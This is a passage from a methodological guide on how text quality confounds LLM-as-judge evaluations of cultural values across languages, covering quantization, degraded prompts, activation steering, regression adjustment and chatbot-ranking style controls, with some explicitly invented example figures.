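A simple check is to rewrite replies that are already clear and fluent. Their scores should hardly change. Suppose these are the averages before and after, again with invented figures:

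| Fluent replies | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Individualist | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Balanced | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Collectivist | 1.5 | 2.2 |

This rewriter makes collectivist and balanced advice more individualist. The problem would be easy to miss in a sample of mostly individualist replies, so the sample needs all three kinds of advice. The crossed validation set can also help check the rewriter, because each clumsy text in it has a fluent counterpart, and the two should get the same score after rewriting.

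The judge's scores aren't enough, since the judge may be reacting to the new style. Native speakers should also write down what each reply recommends, with "nothing" as a possible answer. Each speaker should see only the original or the rewritten version of a reply, so that their interpretation of one doesn't affect how they read the other. If 12 of 100 undecided replies become individualist and 2 become collectivist, the rewriter has added a clear individualist slant. If the speakers find no such changes but the judge's scores move, the judge is probably responding to style.

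It also helps to repeat the rewriting with a model from another company. If the gap between English and Hindi is 0.6 points with one rewriter and 0.1 with the other, the evaluator can't attribute either figure to the original model.

### Calibration with native speakers

Native speakers can check whether a judge's scores are right in their language, but evaluators often skip this check where they need it most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* reviewed 33 papers on multilingual judging and found that 23 compared their judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language. Sometimes that language was only English, as in one paper that built a judge for dialogue in five languages but checked it against people's ratings only in English. The review also warns that knowing a language and knowing its culture are separate skills, so a judge that reads Hindi well may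 still misunderstand advice about an Indian family.

People aren't a perfect standard either. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, two annotators with a guide to the ten values chose the same value for only 62% of the Russian texts. A judge that disagrees with one person isn't necessarily wrong, so each reply needs at least two raters. Good writing may influence people as well. Wu and Piper's participants preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones, and the researchers name fluency and polish as possible reasons, so raters should record what a reply recommends separately from how well it reads.

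The replies used for calibration should come from the evaluation itself and include many vague and clumsy ones. Replies from a model told to express a particular value are a poor substitute. Han and colleagues note that such instructions can make replies less natural and exaggerate the value, so such replies would probably be easier for a judge to score than ordinary advice.

To measure the judge's bias in a language, the evaluator subtracts the speakers' average score from the judge's score for each reply, then averages the differences. With 100 randomly chosen replies per language and a standard deviation of 0.8, the margin of error is about 0.16 points for one language and 0.22 for a comparison between two. That is enough to detect a judge that scores Hindi half a point too low, but not a bias as small as the 0.14-point shift in Claude's advice between languages, which would take at least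 250 replies per language.

The evaluator should also calculate the difference separately for individualist and collectivist replies, as with the crossed validation set, because opposite errors can cancel out. The evaluator can later use these separate figures to adjust statistically for quality.

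## Experiments that change text quality on purpose

Models that write better Hindi usually also differ in size and training, and either difference could change their advice about an arranged marriage. Testing more models doesn't isolate the effect of text quality if the models that write better Hindi still differ in the same ways.

In an experiment, researchers keep the model and the questions the same and change the quality of the text. If a model normally recommends refusing the marriage but hedges after researchers damage its writing, different training can't be the reason. But whatever lowers the quality may also change the advice directly. For example, deleting random words from the question will make the reply worse, but it may also remove the mention of the parents.

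Existing research comes close to such an experiment in three ways:

| Method | What researchers change | What they have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | The precision of the model's weights | Countries and brands named, stereotypes, fairness, toxicity |
| Non-native prompts | The wording of the user's request | The quality of the reply |
| Steering | The model's internal activations | Emphasis on particular values, and fluency |

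Only the research on steering covers cultural values, and there the researchers change the values and check the fluency afterwards.

### Storing the model less precisely

A model's weights, or parameters, usually take up 16 bits of memory each. *Quantization* rounds them to 8, 4 or 3 bits so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. Since the compressed model had the same training as the original, any difference between the two must come from the compression or from chance.

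*Quantization Amplifies Determinism, Not Bias* (Kurtskhalia, 2026) tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) at 16-, 8- and 4-bit precision. Of the English prompts, 218 required the model to name a country, 96 asked for a car brand, and 80 involved no places and served as a check on style. Each version answered every prompt 20 times with the same random seeds, for a total of about 71,000 replies.

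One measure was how often two replies to the same prompt name the same brand. The most extreme case was a prompt about someone who lives in a flat and can only charge a car at public stations. At 16 bits, the 8B model recommended Tesla 13 times, Renault 3 times, and Nissan and Hyundai twice each. The chance that two of these replies match is

(13 × 12 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 1) / (20 × 19) = 0.44.

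At 4 bits, the model recommended Tesla all 20 times, so the chance rose to 1. These are the average changes from 16 to 4 bits, with an asterisk where the change was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests:

| | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of naming the same brand (points) | +5.1* | −0.7 | −2.3 |
| Variety of words on country prompts (different words / all words) | −0.011* | −0.003 | 0.000 |
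| Em dashes per 1,000 words on country prompts | +0.26 | +0.46* | +0.61* |

The 8B model recommended a narrower range of brands, although a minority of scenarios accounted for most of the change. On the country prompts, its vocabulary became less varied, but it named as wide a range of countries as before. The larger models kept the same content and mostly just used more dashes. Compression didn't make the answers more stereotyped at any model size.

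These results don't measure cultural values, since the countries a model names don't show whether it puts parents' wishes first. But they suggest that a loss of variety can push a model's average score on values towards one end of the scale, which an evaluator could easily overlook. Suppose a model advises refusing the marriage in 13 of 20 replies, which score 4.5 each, and accepting it in the other seven, which score 1.5 each. Its average is 3.45. If a compressed version always gave the more common answer, its average would be 4.5. Vague replies, by contrast, pull a score towards the middle.

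Kurtskhalia also found that the 8B model became less certain about individual tokens even as its choice of brand became more predictable. Measuring only token predictability could therefore miss a narrowing of a model's advice.

Stronger compression does more obvious damage. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested four models compressed in seven ways. The 8-bit versions mostly did about as well as the originals on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, but Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 63.1 to 42.6 at 3 bits. Compressed models also more often failed to answer and gave fewer useful replies. The researchers removed empty replies and refusals before scoring, so their results could be distorted in the same way as those of a questionnaire with missing answers.

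Marcuzzi and colleagues measured stereotypes in several ways, with contradictory results. One test compares the probabilities that a model assigns to a stereotyped sentence and to its opposite, and a score of 50 means no overall preference. The 3-bit Llama's score moved from 73.4 to 66.7, but they attribute this apparent drop in bias to uncertainty, because compression had made both kinds of sentence less probable to the models. Another test counts how often a model falls back on a stereotype when the accompanying text doesn't give enough information to answer a question. Llama's bias score on that test rose from 3.8 to 13.0.

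The same could happen with values. Someone who looked only at the probabilities of "accept the match" and "refuse the match" might mistake a damaged model's uncertainty for moderation, even if the advice it writes is as one-sided as before or more so.

Averages can also hide changes in individual replies. Hua and colleagues compared ten models with 50 compressed versions, reply by reply. In one test, 21% of the replies switched between biased and unbiased even where the overall bias score didn't change significantly. Up to 14% switched on the multiple-choice tests, where failed replies can't explain the changes because the researchers took each model's most probable option as its answer. Replies were 3 to 11 times as likely to change if the original model had been uncertain about them. When the researchers made models less certain before compressing them, more of the answers changed, which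 suggests that uncertainty is a cause.

Changing text quality might switch ten replies in a hundred from individualist to collectivist and ten the other way. The average would stay the same, but one user in five would get the opposite advice. An experiment on quality should therefore compare individual replies as well as averages.

Marcuzzi and colleagues and Hua and colleagues both studied social bias, not cultural values. Compression is also a rather imprecise way to study text quality, since it can affect a model's comprehension and recall as well as its writing. If a 3-bit model gave more neutral advice about the marriage, it might have misinterpreted the question.

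### Making the question harder to read

Researchers can also make the prompt worse without changing the model. *Lost in Translation* used real writing requests that people had typed to chatbots in Chinese. A language model translated each request into English several times, with instructions to vary the quality of the content, organization, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics (such as spelling) across four levels each. This produced 190,911 prompts, and 34 open models answered the same 5,000 of them. Another language model then graded the replies out of 5, using a good translation as a reference for what the user had wanted.

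Raising a prompt by one level in one respect improved the replies by 0.04 to 0.14 points. The worst and best levels are three steps apart, so going from worst to best would improve them by 0.12 to 0.42 points. Making the model ten times larger improved them by about 0.21 points.

The models rarely copied spelling and grammar mistakes into their replies, but they tended to match the prompt's organization and vocabulary. Spelling mistakes in a prompt therefore test how well a model reads, and will have little effect on the grammar of its replies.

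Some of the worse replies may have been reasonable answers to a changed question. At the lowest content level, the translator was told to make the ideas vague, and a vague request contains less information. People who checked 100 of the translations rated them 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, which is good, but a value question may depend on a single detail, such as whether the woman has already said no.

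To measure values with this method, researchers would need to replace the writing tasks with dilemmas. Native speakers would check that every version of a dilemma keeps the same facts. The value judge would see a clean version of the question beside each reply, so the user's mistakes couldn't influence the score.

A harder problem is that non-native English suggests where a user comes from. A model might adapt its advice to that, even if it understood the question perfectly. Naming the user's country in every version would help, and so would adding a version with the kind of mistakes that anyone makes in a hurry:

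- **Clear**: "My parents have arranged a marriage for me. I don't know the man. Should I accept?"
- **Hurried**: "my parnets have aranged a mariage for me, i dont know teh man, shoud i acept"
- **Non-native**: "Parents of me have arrange marriage. The man I am not knowing. I should accept?"

If the advice becomes more collectivist only for the non-native version, the model is probably reacting to what the mistakes suggest about the user. If it changes just as much for the hurried version, the more likely reason is that the mistakes make the text harder to read.

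### Pushing a model towards a value

Steering approaches the question from the other side. While a model writes, each layer of its network represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its activations. To steer a model towards tradition, for example, researchers collect pairs of texts about the same situation, one supporting tradition and one opposing it. They record the activations for both and work out the direction in which they differ. As the model writes, they add a push in that direction:

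new activations = old activations + strength × direction.

In *VISPA*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this for 31 values, including Schwartz's ten values and Hofstede's six dimensions. For each question, their system selects six relevant values and writes a comment steered towards each. Another model then combines the comments into one answer. All the tests were in English.

Steering raised the perplexity of the text from 13.98 to 16.05, which Zheng and colleagues consider a minimal loss of quality. The rates of repetition and gibberish are less reassuring. They were 17.3% and 0.7% with the default steering method, and 15.3% and 11.9% with a simpler method that only averages the differences between the paired texts. Zheng and colleagues give no rates for unsteered text to compare these with.

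The damage also depended on the value. The gibberish rate was 2.7% for tradition and 3.1% for self-direction, but 7.2% for conformity and 10.6% for universalism. If a judge found less universalism than tradition in such texts, that could be partly because more of the universalism texts were gibberish. The figures for individual values don't include any of Hofstede's dimensions, so it is unclear how badly steering towards individualism damages the text.

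To check that the directions mattered, Zheng and colleagues also pushed the model in random directions. The final answers then covered 12% to 27% of the values on a reference list for each situation, compared with 30% to 38% for the real directions. For three of the five models that wrote the final answers, coverage was 6 to 11 percentage points lower than when they answered without steered comments. This may be because a random push makes text worse without favouring any value, and a program recognises fewer values in worse text. However, Zheng and colleagues compared only the values, not the fluency of the comments.

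Pan and colleagues tested fluency more directly. They steered Llama 3.2 3B's answers to questions about climate towards scientific accuracy, economic efficiency, social justice or the interests of future generations, which are emphases in a debate rather than cultural values. The four directions overlap, so steering towards one also affects the others, and the researchers developed a correction that cancels the overlap. For example, when they steered the model towards accuracy without the correction and asked how to persuade a landlord to improve the insulation, it wrote about saving money. With the correction, it told the tenant to inspect the walls and take photographs as evidence.

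GPT-4o rated the writing from 1 to 5, with instructions to ignore the content. On 50 questions, fluency averaged 4.16 without steering, 3.98 with uncorrected steering and 4.00 with the correction. On a larger set of 100 questions, the researchers also tried simply instructing the model to emphasize a value, and combining the instruction with corrected steering:

| | Net shift towards the chosen value (points) | Fluency |
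|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 4.15 |
| Instruction only | 17.1 | 4.03 |
| Steering only | 12.9 | 3.97 |
| Both, with steering at half strength | 27.7 | 3.99 |
| Both, with steering at full strength | 37.3 | 4.01 |

The net shift is how often a judge found more of the chosen value than in the unsteered answer, minus how often it found more of the other three values. It was nearly three times as large with the strongest combination as with steering alone, while fluency hardly changed.

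*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* found larger losses. It tested four models, each in a version trained only to predict text and a version trained to follow instructions. Steering was meant either to make a model write about a topic, such as carrots, or to stop it from producing toxic language. In the models trained only to predict text, steering that introduced the topic made the text much less fluent, partly because the models repeated themselves ("If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot"). The models trained to follow instructions stayed fluent, but steering barely introduced the topic.

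High fluency after steering may therefore only mean that the steering had little effect. Pan and colleagues used a model trained to follow instructions. With corrected steering alone, the judge detected more of the chosen value in only 56.8% of comparisons, where 50% means no effect. But a small effect can't fully explain the high fluency, because adding the instruction produced a much larger shift at about the same fluency.

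The perplexity figures for *VISPA* are weaker evidence. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, perplexity had a rank correlation of zero with rated fluency across 48 combinations of model and method, partly because some well-written text was too original to be predictable. The number of different words divided by the total number of words had a much higher correlation with rated fluency (0.81). However, that ratio mostly detects repetition, and it falls as texts get longer.

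### Why steady fluency doesn't settle the question

If values move while fluency hardly does, a model can express different values in almost equally fluent text. A difference in values between English and Hindi therefore doesn't have to involve a difference in fluency. But this doesn't show that a loss of fluency would leave the values alone. Suppose that

change in value score = *b* × change in fluency + *c* × push towards the value.

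Steering experiments vary how strongly they push the model towards a value, so they provide evidence about *c*. To learn about *b*, researchers have to change fluency without pushing the model towards any value.

The steering results are compatible with a large *b*. In the 50-question test by Pan and colleagues, corrected steering lowered fluency by only 0.16 points. If *b* were 1, so that a one-point change in fluency moved the value score by one point, this drop would move the value score by only 0.16. With the same *b*, a two-point difference in fluency between a model's English and Swahili would create a two-point gap in value scores, half the length of a scale from 1 to 5.

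An average can also hide some very bad replies. Fluency averages 4 if every reply scores 4, but also if three quarters score 5 and a quarter score 1. In the second case, a judge might not be able to interpret a quarter of the replies.

### A direct test

None of these studies changed the quality of replies in several languages and measured the cultural values in them. A direct test could combine their methods. It might use 125 dilemmas about marriage, work and family, in English, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili, with the same country named in every version of a dilemma. There would be four levels of quality, from normal to barely readable, and two ways of lowering it:

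- **Adding errors to finished replies.** The model writes normally, and native speakers then make clumsy versions, as for the crossed validation set. If the value score moves, the judge is reacting to the writing.
- **Disturbing the model as it writes.** Researchers push the activations in random directions with increasing strength. The value score can then move because the judge struggles with the text or because the advice itself has changed.

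Researchers can increase the strength of random pushes gradually, which is an advantage over compression. Random pushes also barely favour any value. In a layer with 4,096 activations, the typical overlap between a random direction and any given value direction is about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, on a scale where 1 means identical. By comparison, the four climate directions overlapped with one another by 0.54 to 0.87. Repeating the test with about 20 random directions would average out most of the effect of the remaining overlap. The researchers would first have to confirm that the pushes lower fluency, since models trained to follow instructions may stay fluent despite them. Repeating part of the test with compressed models would show whether the result depends on the kind of damage.

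The value judge would score the replies in random order, without knowing their quality level or the purpose of the test, and could answer "unclear". Different raters would score fluency. The judge would still see bad grammar despite the blinding, so the test needs the finished replies with added errors. For a sample of replies at each quality level, native speakers would also write down what each reply recommends.

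With five replies per dilemma, the disturbed model and its normal version would produce 125 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 10,000 replies. If the change in a dilemma's average score has a standard deviation of 0.8, then 125 dilemmas give about an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 points in one language. The researchers should analyse individualist and collectivist replies separately, and run the normal model twice to see how much the scores change by chance. In a similar check, Kurtskhalia regenerated the compressed 8B model's replies, and the increase in repeated brands was 4.4 points instead of 5.1.

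It is important to publish the predictions before generating any replies. Each of the four possible relations between quality and values predicts a different pattern:

| Relation | Errors added to finished replies | Model disturbed as it writes | English damaged until it is only as fluent as the Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality distorts the measurement | Scores move towards the middle | Scores move about as much, but speakers record the same advice | The gap between the languages shrinks |
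| Language affects values through quality | Scores stay the same | Scores move, and speakers record different advice | The gap shrinks |
| A shared cause affects both | Scores stay the same | Scores stay the same | The gap remains, and such gaps are largest in the languages the model writes worst |
| The two are unrelated | Scores stay the same | Scores stay the same | The gap remains, and such gaps have no connection with how well the model writes |

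Real results would probably be a mixture. Here is an invented example, with both scores from 1 to 5:

| Replies | Fluency | Value score |
|---|---|---|
| English, normal | 5 | 4.5 |
| English, errors added afterwards | 3 | 3.9 |
| English, model disturbed as it writes | 3 | 3.6 |
| Hindi, normal | 3 | 3.0 |

The gap between normal English and normal Hindi is 1.5 points. Errors alone lower the English score by 0.6, so about that much of the gap could be a fault of the judge. Disturbing the model lowers the score by another 0.3, which is a real change in the advice if the speakers' notes confirm it. The remaining 0.6 persists at equal fluency and needs another explanation, such as the content of the training texts or the wording of the translated questions.

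This calculation assumes that damaged English resembles weak Hindi. It may not, because a model trained on little Hindi might write stiff, formal sentences rather than broken ones. The judge may also score bad English more accurately than bad Hindi. Native speakers can check this by correcting the Hindi replies without changing the recommendations in them. If the corrected replies score 3.8 instead of 3.0, the judge's error in Hindi is 0.8 points, which is larger than the estimate from the English replies.

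A shared cause would be hard to tell from no relation at all, because the predictions differ only in the pattern across languages. Four languages give only three comparisons with English, and three gaps can easily match differences in fluency by chance. Adding more languages would help, but training several small models from scratch would be more conclusive. Some would train on less Hindi text with the same mix of subjects, and others on the same amount of Hindi text with more religious writing. If scarce and one-sided training text is the shared cause, the amount of text should mainly affect how well the models write Hindi, and the mix of subjects should mainly affect what they advise.

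## Adjusting for quality in the analysis

Once every reply has a value score and a quality score, an evaluator can compare two languages with or without adjusting for quality. The unadjusted comparison shows how the values users encounter differ between the languages, while the adjusted one estimates how much they would differ if the replies were of equal quality. Evaluators should decide which comparison they need before they look at the results, or they may be tempted to lead with the more striking figure.

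### When adjusting helps and when it misleads

Adjusting for quality works best when poor writing distorts only the measurement. If a judge gives a 3 to any Hindi reply it can't follow, comparing replies of equal quality removes most of that error, provided the unclear replies give similar advice to the clear ones.

If the language of a prompt changes a model's advice by changing the quality of the text, adjusting for quality removes part of a real difference, and sometimes it overcorrects. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained a model to write shorter, plainer Korean, and the share of required warnings that its investment guidance included fell from 27.6% to 6.1%. In a regression that adjusted for length, the retrained model appeared to give more warnings than the original. Han rejected that result because the training itself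 had shortened the replies, and instead asked both models for replies of a set length. At 400 and 800 characters, the retrained model's share of required warnings was 3 to 5 percentage points lower, and at 100 and 200 characters there was no clear difference. Length could therefore account for most of the drop, but there was no sign that the retraining had increased warnings.

Adjusting for a mediator can still be informative if the author identifies it as one. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) found that giving models a persona made their replies longer and sharply lowered their odds of keeping to a task's constraints. Adjusting for length barely changed the odds ratio (0.124 before, 0.127 after), so longer replies explain little of that decline. Personas also appeared to increase made-up content, but this effect disappeared after the adjustment. The paper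 concludes only that this harm wasn't independent of length, not that it was false.

Adjusting for quality can even create a difference between languages that doesn't exist. Suppose a model gives identical advice in English and Hindi. On a scale of individualism, its replies score 4 on each of 50 simple dilemmas and 2 on each of 50 complicated ones, so both languages average 3. All the English replies are well written, but in Hindi the model writes well only about the simple dilemmas and 10 of the complicated ones. An evaluator who compares only the well-written replies gets 3.0 for English and 3.67 for Hindi, and may report that the model is more individualist in Hindi. Using only the 60 dilemmas with well-written replies in both languages avoids this mistake, because both then average 3.67.

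Han describes a real case from a Korean test of social bias, in which the right answer to an ambiguous question is that nobody can tell. After safety training, 93% of the answers that named someone were stereotyped, up from 86%. But the number of stereotyped answers fell from 1,397 to 535, and 517 of those 535 had also been stereotyped before the training. The share rose only because the other answers that named someone fell by a larger proportion.

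### A worked example

These are invented results for 100 replies in each language, with value scores from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist):

| | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies | 90, averaging 3.8 | 40, averaging 3.6 |
| Poor replies | 10, averaging 3.0 | 60, averaging 3.0 |
| Average of all replies | 3.72 | 3.24 |
| Average if 65% were good | 3.52 | 3.39 |

The raw gap is 0.48. To adjust it, the evaluator weights each language's average to the same mix of good and poor replies. Of all 200 replies, 65% are good, so the adjusted English average is 0.65 × 3.8 + 0.35 × 3.0 = 3.52. The same calculation for Hindi gives 3.39, and the gap shrinks to 0.13.

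The adjusted gap depends on which language's mix of good and poor replies is used. Good replies differ by 0.2 between the languages and poor ones don't differ, so the adjusted gap is 0.18 with the English mix and 0.08 with the Hindi one. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.8, the margin of error is about 0.23 for the raw gap and 0.27 for the adjusted one. The replies users read therefore clearly differ between the languages, but at equal quality the difference could be zero or as large as 0.4.

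One of two explanations that fit these figures is that the judge scores unclear text as neutral. If so, the poor replies' scores don't reflect the advice in them, and the best estimate of the difference is 0.2, from the good replies alone. Even the adjusted figure of 0.13 would be too low, because it counts the poor replies as evidence that the languages agree.

Alternatively, scarce training text may affect both quality and values. The model may have learned from little Hindi text on some family matters, and most of that text may favour compromise. On those subjects it would write badly and recommend compromising with the parents, so the judge would be right to give a 3. The whole gap of 0.48 would then be a real difference in advice, and the adjustment would wrongly remove most of it.

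Native speakers can help to separate these explanations by reading the 70 poor Hindi replies and correcting their language, so that the judge can score them again. If the speakers find that many of the replies clearly take a side, or if the corrected replies average about 3.6, the judge was reacting to the writing. If the speakers, like the judge, find compromise in the replies and the corrected versions still average 3.0, the advice itself is moderate. Training small models on different Hindi texts, as in the direct test, would then show whether the model gives moderate advice because of its training text or because it writes badly.

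A placebo test can show how much of the raw gap differences in text quality alone would produce. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) used one to re-examine an apparent difference between conservative and liberal forum users in how similar their comments had become. It replaced each comment with a random one of about the same length, regardless of topic, date or author, and repeated the analysis 50 times. The random comments reproduced 81% of the difference on average, and 58% of the repeats gave a statistically significant result.

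For the Hindi example, the evaluator would replace each reply's value score with that of a randomly chosen reply of the same quality, in either language. The average placebo gap is 0.37, or 77% of the raw gap of 0.48. Most of the raw gap therefore can't count as evidence of a difference beyond quality, though this doesn't show which explanation is right.

### The regression

With finer quality scores, many dilemmas and several models, a regression does the same job:

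value score = intercept + *a* × language + *b* × quality + *c* × language × quality + item effect + model effect + error

- **The intercept** is the average English score when quality is zero.
- **Language** is 0 for English and 1 for Hindi, so *a* is the gap when quality is zero. Subtracting a chosen level from every quality score first makes *a* the gap at that level.
- **Quality** is the rating of the reply, and *b* is how much the English value score changes when quality rises by one.
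- **The interaction**, *c*, allows quality to matter more in one language than in the other. Without it, the regression assumes the same gap at every level of quality.
- **The item effect** is a separate starting level for each dilemma, since some dilemmas attract more individualist advice in every language. It prevents the error in the example of simple and complicated dilemmas.
- **The model effect** is a separate starting level for each model. For a claim about models in general, the evaluator should also let the language gap vary from model to model.

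In the worked example, with quality as 1 for good and 0 for poor, the intercept is 3.0, *a* is 0, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is −0.2. At the average quality of 0.65, Hindi therefore scores 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13 lower, as before. Without the interaction, the regression would give a difference of 0.15, because it would weight the good and poor replies differently.

Replies to the same dilemma tend to resemble each other, so the evaluator should cluster the standard errors by dilemma. Han's test of social bias had 8,139 ambiguous questions built from only 264 templates. All three models with the new writing style differed significantly from the original when Han treated the questions as independent, but only one did when Han resampled whole templates.

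A similar regression can test the value judge. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, wanted to know whether language models overrate their own writing. In simplified form, their equation is:

judge's score = judge's baseline + slope × human score + bonus for its own text + error

Including the human score keeps a model from looking biased just because it writes well and gives itself high marks. Even with this adjustment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own text too highly across 5,364 replies from nine models. In a test of a value judge, the human score would be the native speakers' rating of what a reply recommends, and a bonus for Hindi would replace the bonus for the judge's own text. The evaluator should fit the equation separately to good and poor replies. If the slope is 1 for good replies and 0.3 for poor ones, the judge is probably pulling its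 scores for poor replies towards the middle.

A check that takes less work is to use two scoring methods that the writing affects differently. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) disabled an empathy-related direction in a Gemma model's activations, which also changed the length of its replies. A language model that scored the replies for empathy gave higher scores to longer ones, but a separate classifier did not. Disabling the direction lowered the classifier's scores by 0.199 before adjusting for length and by 0.193 after, so the paper bases its main claim on the classifier.

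### Where the adjustment breaks down

**The languages don't overlap in quality.** If every English reply rates 4 or 5 for quality and every Hindi reply rates 1 to 3, there are no replies of equal quality to compare. The regression still produces a number by extending each language's line into a range where that language has no replies. Evaluators should plot the quality scores for both languages, compare them only where they overlap, and report how many replies they excluded. In the worked example, the average for poor English replies comes from only 10 replies and has a margin of error of about 0.5. If there is no overlap, the evaluator has to create some by correcting Hindi replies or damaging English ones.

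**The quality score contains errors, which make the adjustment incomplete.** Suppose quality explains the whole gap, so that good replies average 3.8 and poor ones 3.0 in both languages, with the same numbers of good and poor replies as before. The raw gap is 0.40, and a perfect adjustment would reduce it to zero. If the rater mislabels one reply in ten, the adjusted gap is 0.20. If the rater mislabels one in five, it is 0.30, so three quarters of the gap remains and the author wrongly believes that quality can't explain it.

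Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their nested regressions. Averaging several independent ratings reduces the errors, and the evaluator can repeat the adjustment with different assumed error rates to see how much the result depends on them. But if the rater is systematically harsher on Hindi, or gives higher quality scores to individualist replies, more ratings from the same rater won't remove that bias.

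**There are too few models.** A study with twenty thousand replies from six models still has a sample of only six when it compares models. Suppose an author claims that models with better Hindi differ less between languages, and has tested three that write it well and three that write it badly. There are 20 ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even a perfect separation has a two-sided *p*-value of 2/20 = 0.10. Han ran into the same limit when comparing three training runs with three others. With four models in each group, the minimum falls to 2/70 = 0.03, though models from one company share so much training that they aren't independent. Rystrøm and colleagues had only three models in each family for their mixed-effects regression. With so few models, it is safer to make claims only about the ones tested.

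### Length and style control in chatbot rankings

Adjustments like these became common in chatbot rankings in 2024. AlpacaEval, a benchmark for following instructions, used GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The judge favoured long answers. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, modelled the verdicts as

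chance of winning = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term).

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers, and the instruction term depends on the instruction's difficulty. Setting the length term to zero estimates how often the model would win if the answers were equally long. With this adjustment, the baseline model's results ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the correlation with a ranking based on human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

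Dubois and colleagues regarded length as a mediator and deliberately removed its effect. They also found a way to exploit the adjustment. When they cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, the length term absorbed the resulting losses, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length term reduced this to 12.2%. Similarly, if a model's Hindi replies are both badly written and evasive, adjusting for text quality may wrongly remove the effect of the evasiveness too.

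Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers from two unnamed models, provided the human ranking. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the site's own adjustment, which controls for length and for the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Length had by far the largest coefficient (0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists). With the controls, GPT-4o mini dropped from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS notes that the analysis is observational, and that explaining the reasoning could make an answer both longer and better.

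Spiliopoulou and colleagues found evidence for that concern. Their judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the association nearly disappeared once the researchers accounted for human ratings. If the human ratings were accurate, the longer answers deserved their higher scores, and controlling for length alone would have removed some real quality. However, the human raters may have had the same preference for length.

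Later rankings added more controls. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) controlled for emojis and five levels of sentiment, but warned that a positive tone may go together with better answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) controlled for loading time as well as length and formatting, because users preferred slower answers. Controlling for loading time alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering from 2nd place to 7th. If the extra reasoning made some answers better, this control removed part of that improvement from the model's score.

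A control that works in one setting may not work in another. Arena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, stopped using style control by default on its search leaderboard in August 2025 after noticing that style had different effects there, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The effect of quality on value scores may also differ between languages, so the regression needs an interaction between quality and language.

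An alternative is to tell the judge to ignore style. Style bias is worth reducing, since *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured it at 0.10 to 0.76 in five judge models, compared with at most 0.04 for bias from the order of the answers. However, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) found that judges told to ignore citations and formatting could also become worse at recognising answers that really were better. It recommends reporting this loss together with the reduction in bias. For a value judge, an evaluator can measure both by running the crossed validation set with and without the instruction.

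### A protocol for the whole evaluation

1. **Choose the question.** State whether the evaluation concerns the values users meet or values at equal quality, name the value scale, and set the smallest difference that would matter. Publish this plan before collecting replies.
2. **Prepare the questions.** Write at least two English wordings and two independent translations of each, and name the same country in every version. In questionnaires, also vary the order of the options and include reverse-keyed items.
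3. **Test the instruments.** Run the quality score and the value judge on a crossed validation set in each language. Replace either one if it fails.
4. **Collect the replies.** Ask every question several times in each language with the same settings, and keep the raw text.
5. **Sort out the failures.** Count refusals, wrong languages and wrong formats separately, and work out bounds for the missing answers.
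6. **Score quality and values separately.** Use different raters for each, hide the other score from them, and let the value judge answer "unclear".
7. **Calibrate with native speakers.** Have at least two of them record what each of about 100 random replies per language recommends.
8. **Calculate the unadjusted gap.** Cluster the standard errors by question.
9. **Adjust for quality if the question requires it.** Check the overlap first, then run the regression and the placebo test, and repeat the adjustment with plausible errors in the quality score.
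10. **Test the explanation.** If the adjustment changes the conclusion, correct some of the poor replies or lower the quality of some good ones, and score them again.

### What to publish

Arena publishes four of its leaderboards both with and without style control, so readers can see what the adjustment changes. An evaluation of values should do the same, with these tables:

| Table | Contents |
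|---|---|
| Replies | Usable, refused, wrong-language, wrong-format and unclear replies, for each model and language |
| Quality | The distribution of quality scores in each language, and how closely the raters agreed |
| Value judge | Results on the crossed validation set, and the average difference from native speakers' scores for individualist and collectivist replies separately |
| Values | Unadjusted and adjusted gaps with margins of error, and the numbers of questions, replies and models |
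| Robustness | The gap for each wording, translation, judge and treatment of failed replies |

The prompts and raw replies should be public too, so that others can score them again with a better judge.

### Results that rule out a claim

An author should not claim that a model expresses different values in two languages if any of these is true:

- Two wordings in the same language differ as much as the two languages do, and averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem.
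- The bounds for failed replies include a gap of zero, and the author can't justify an assumption about what those replies would have been.
- The value judge fails the crossed validation set in either language, or its error in calibration is as large as the gap.
- The gap disappears or reverses with another reasonable judge or translation.

The author should not claim that the languages differ at equal text quality if their texts hardly overlap in quality, if the adjusted gap is no larger than its margin of error, or if plausible errors in the quality score could explain that gap. The author can still report a difference in the advice that users read, provided that native speakers confirm it.

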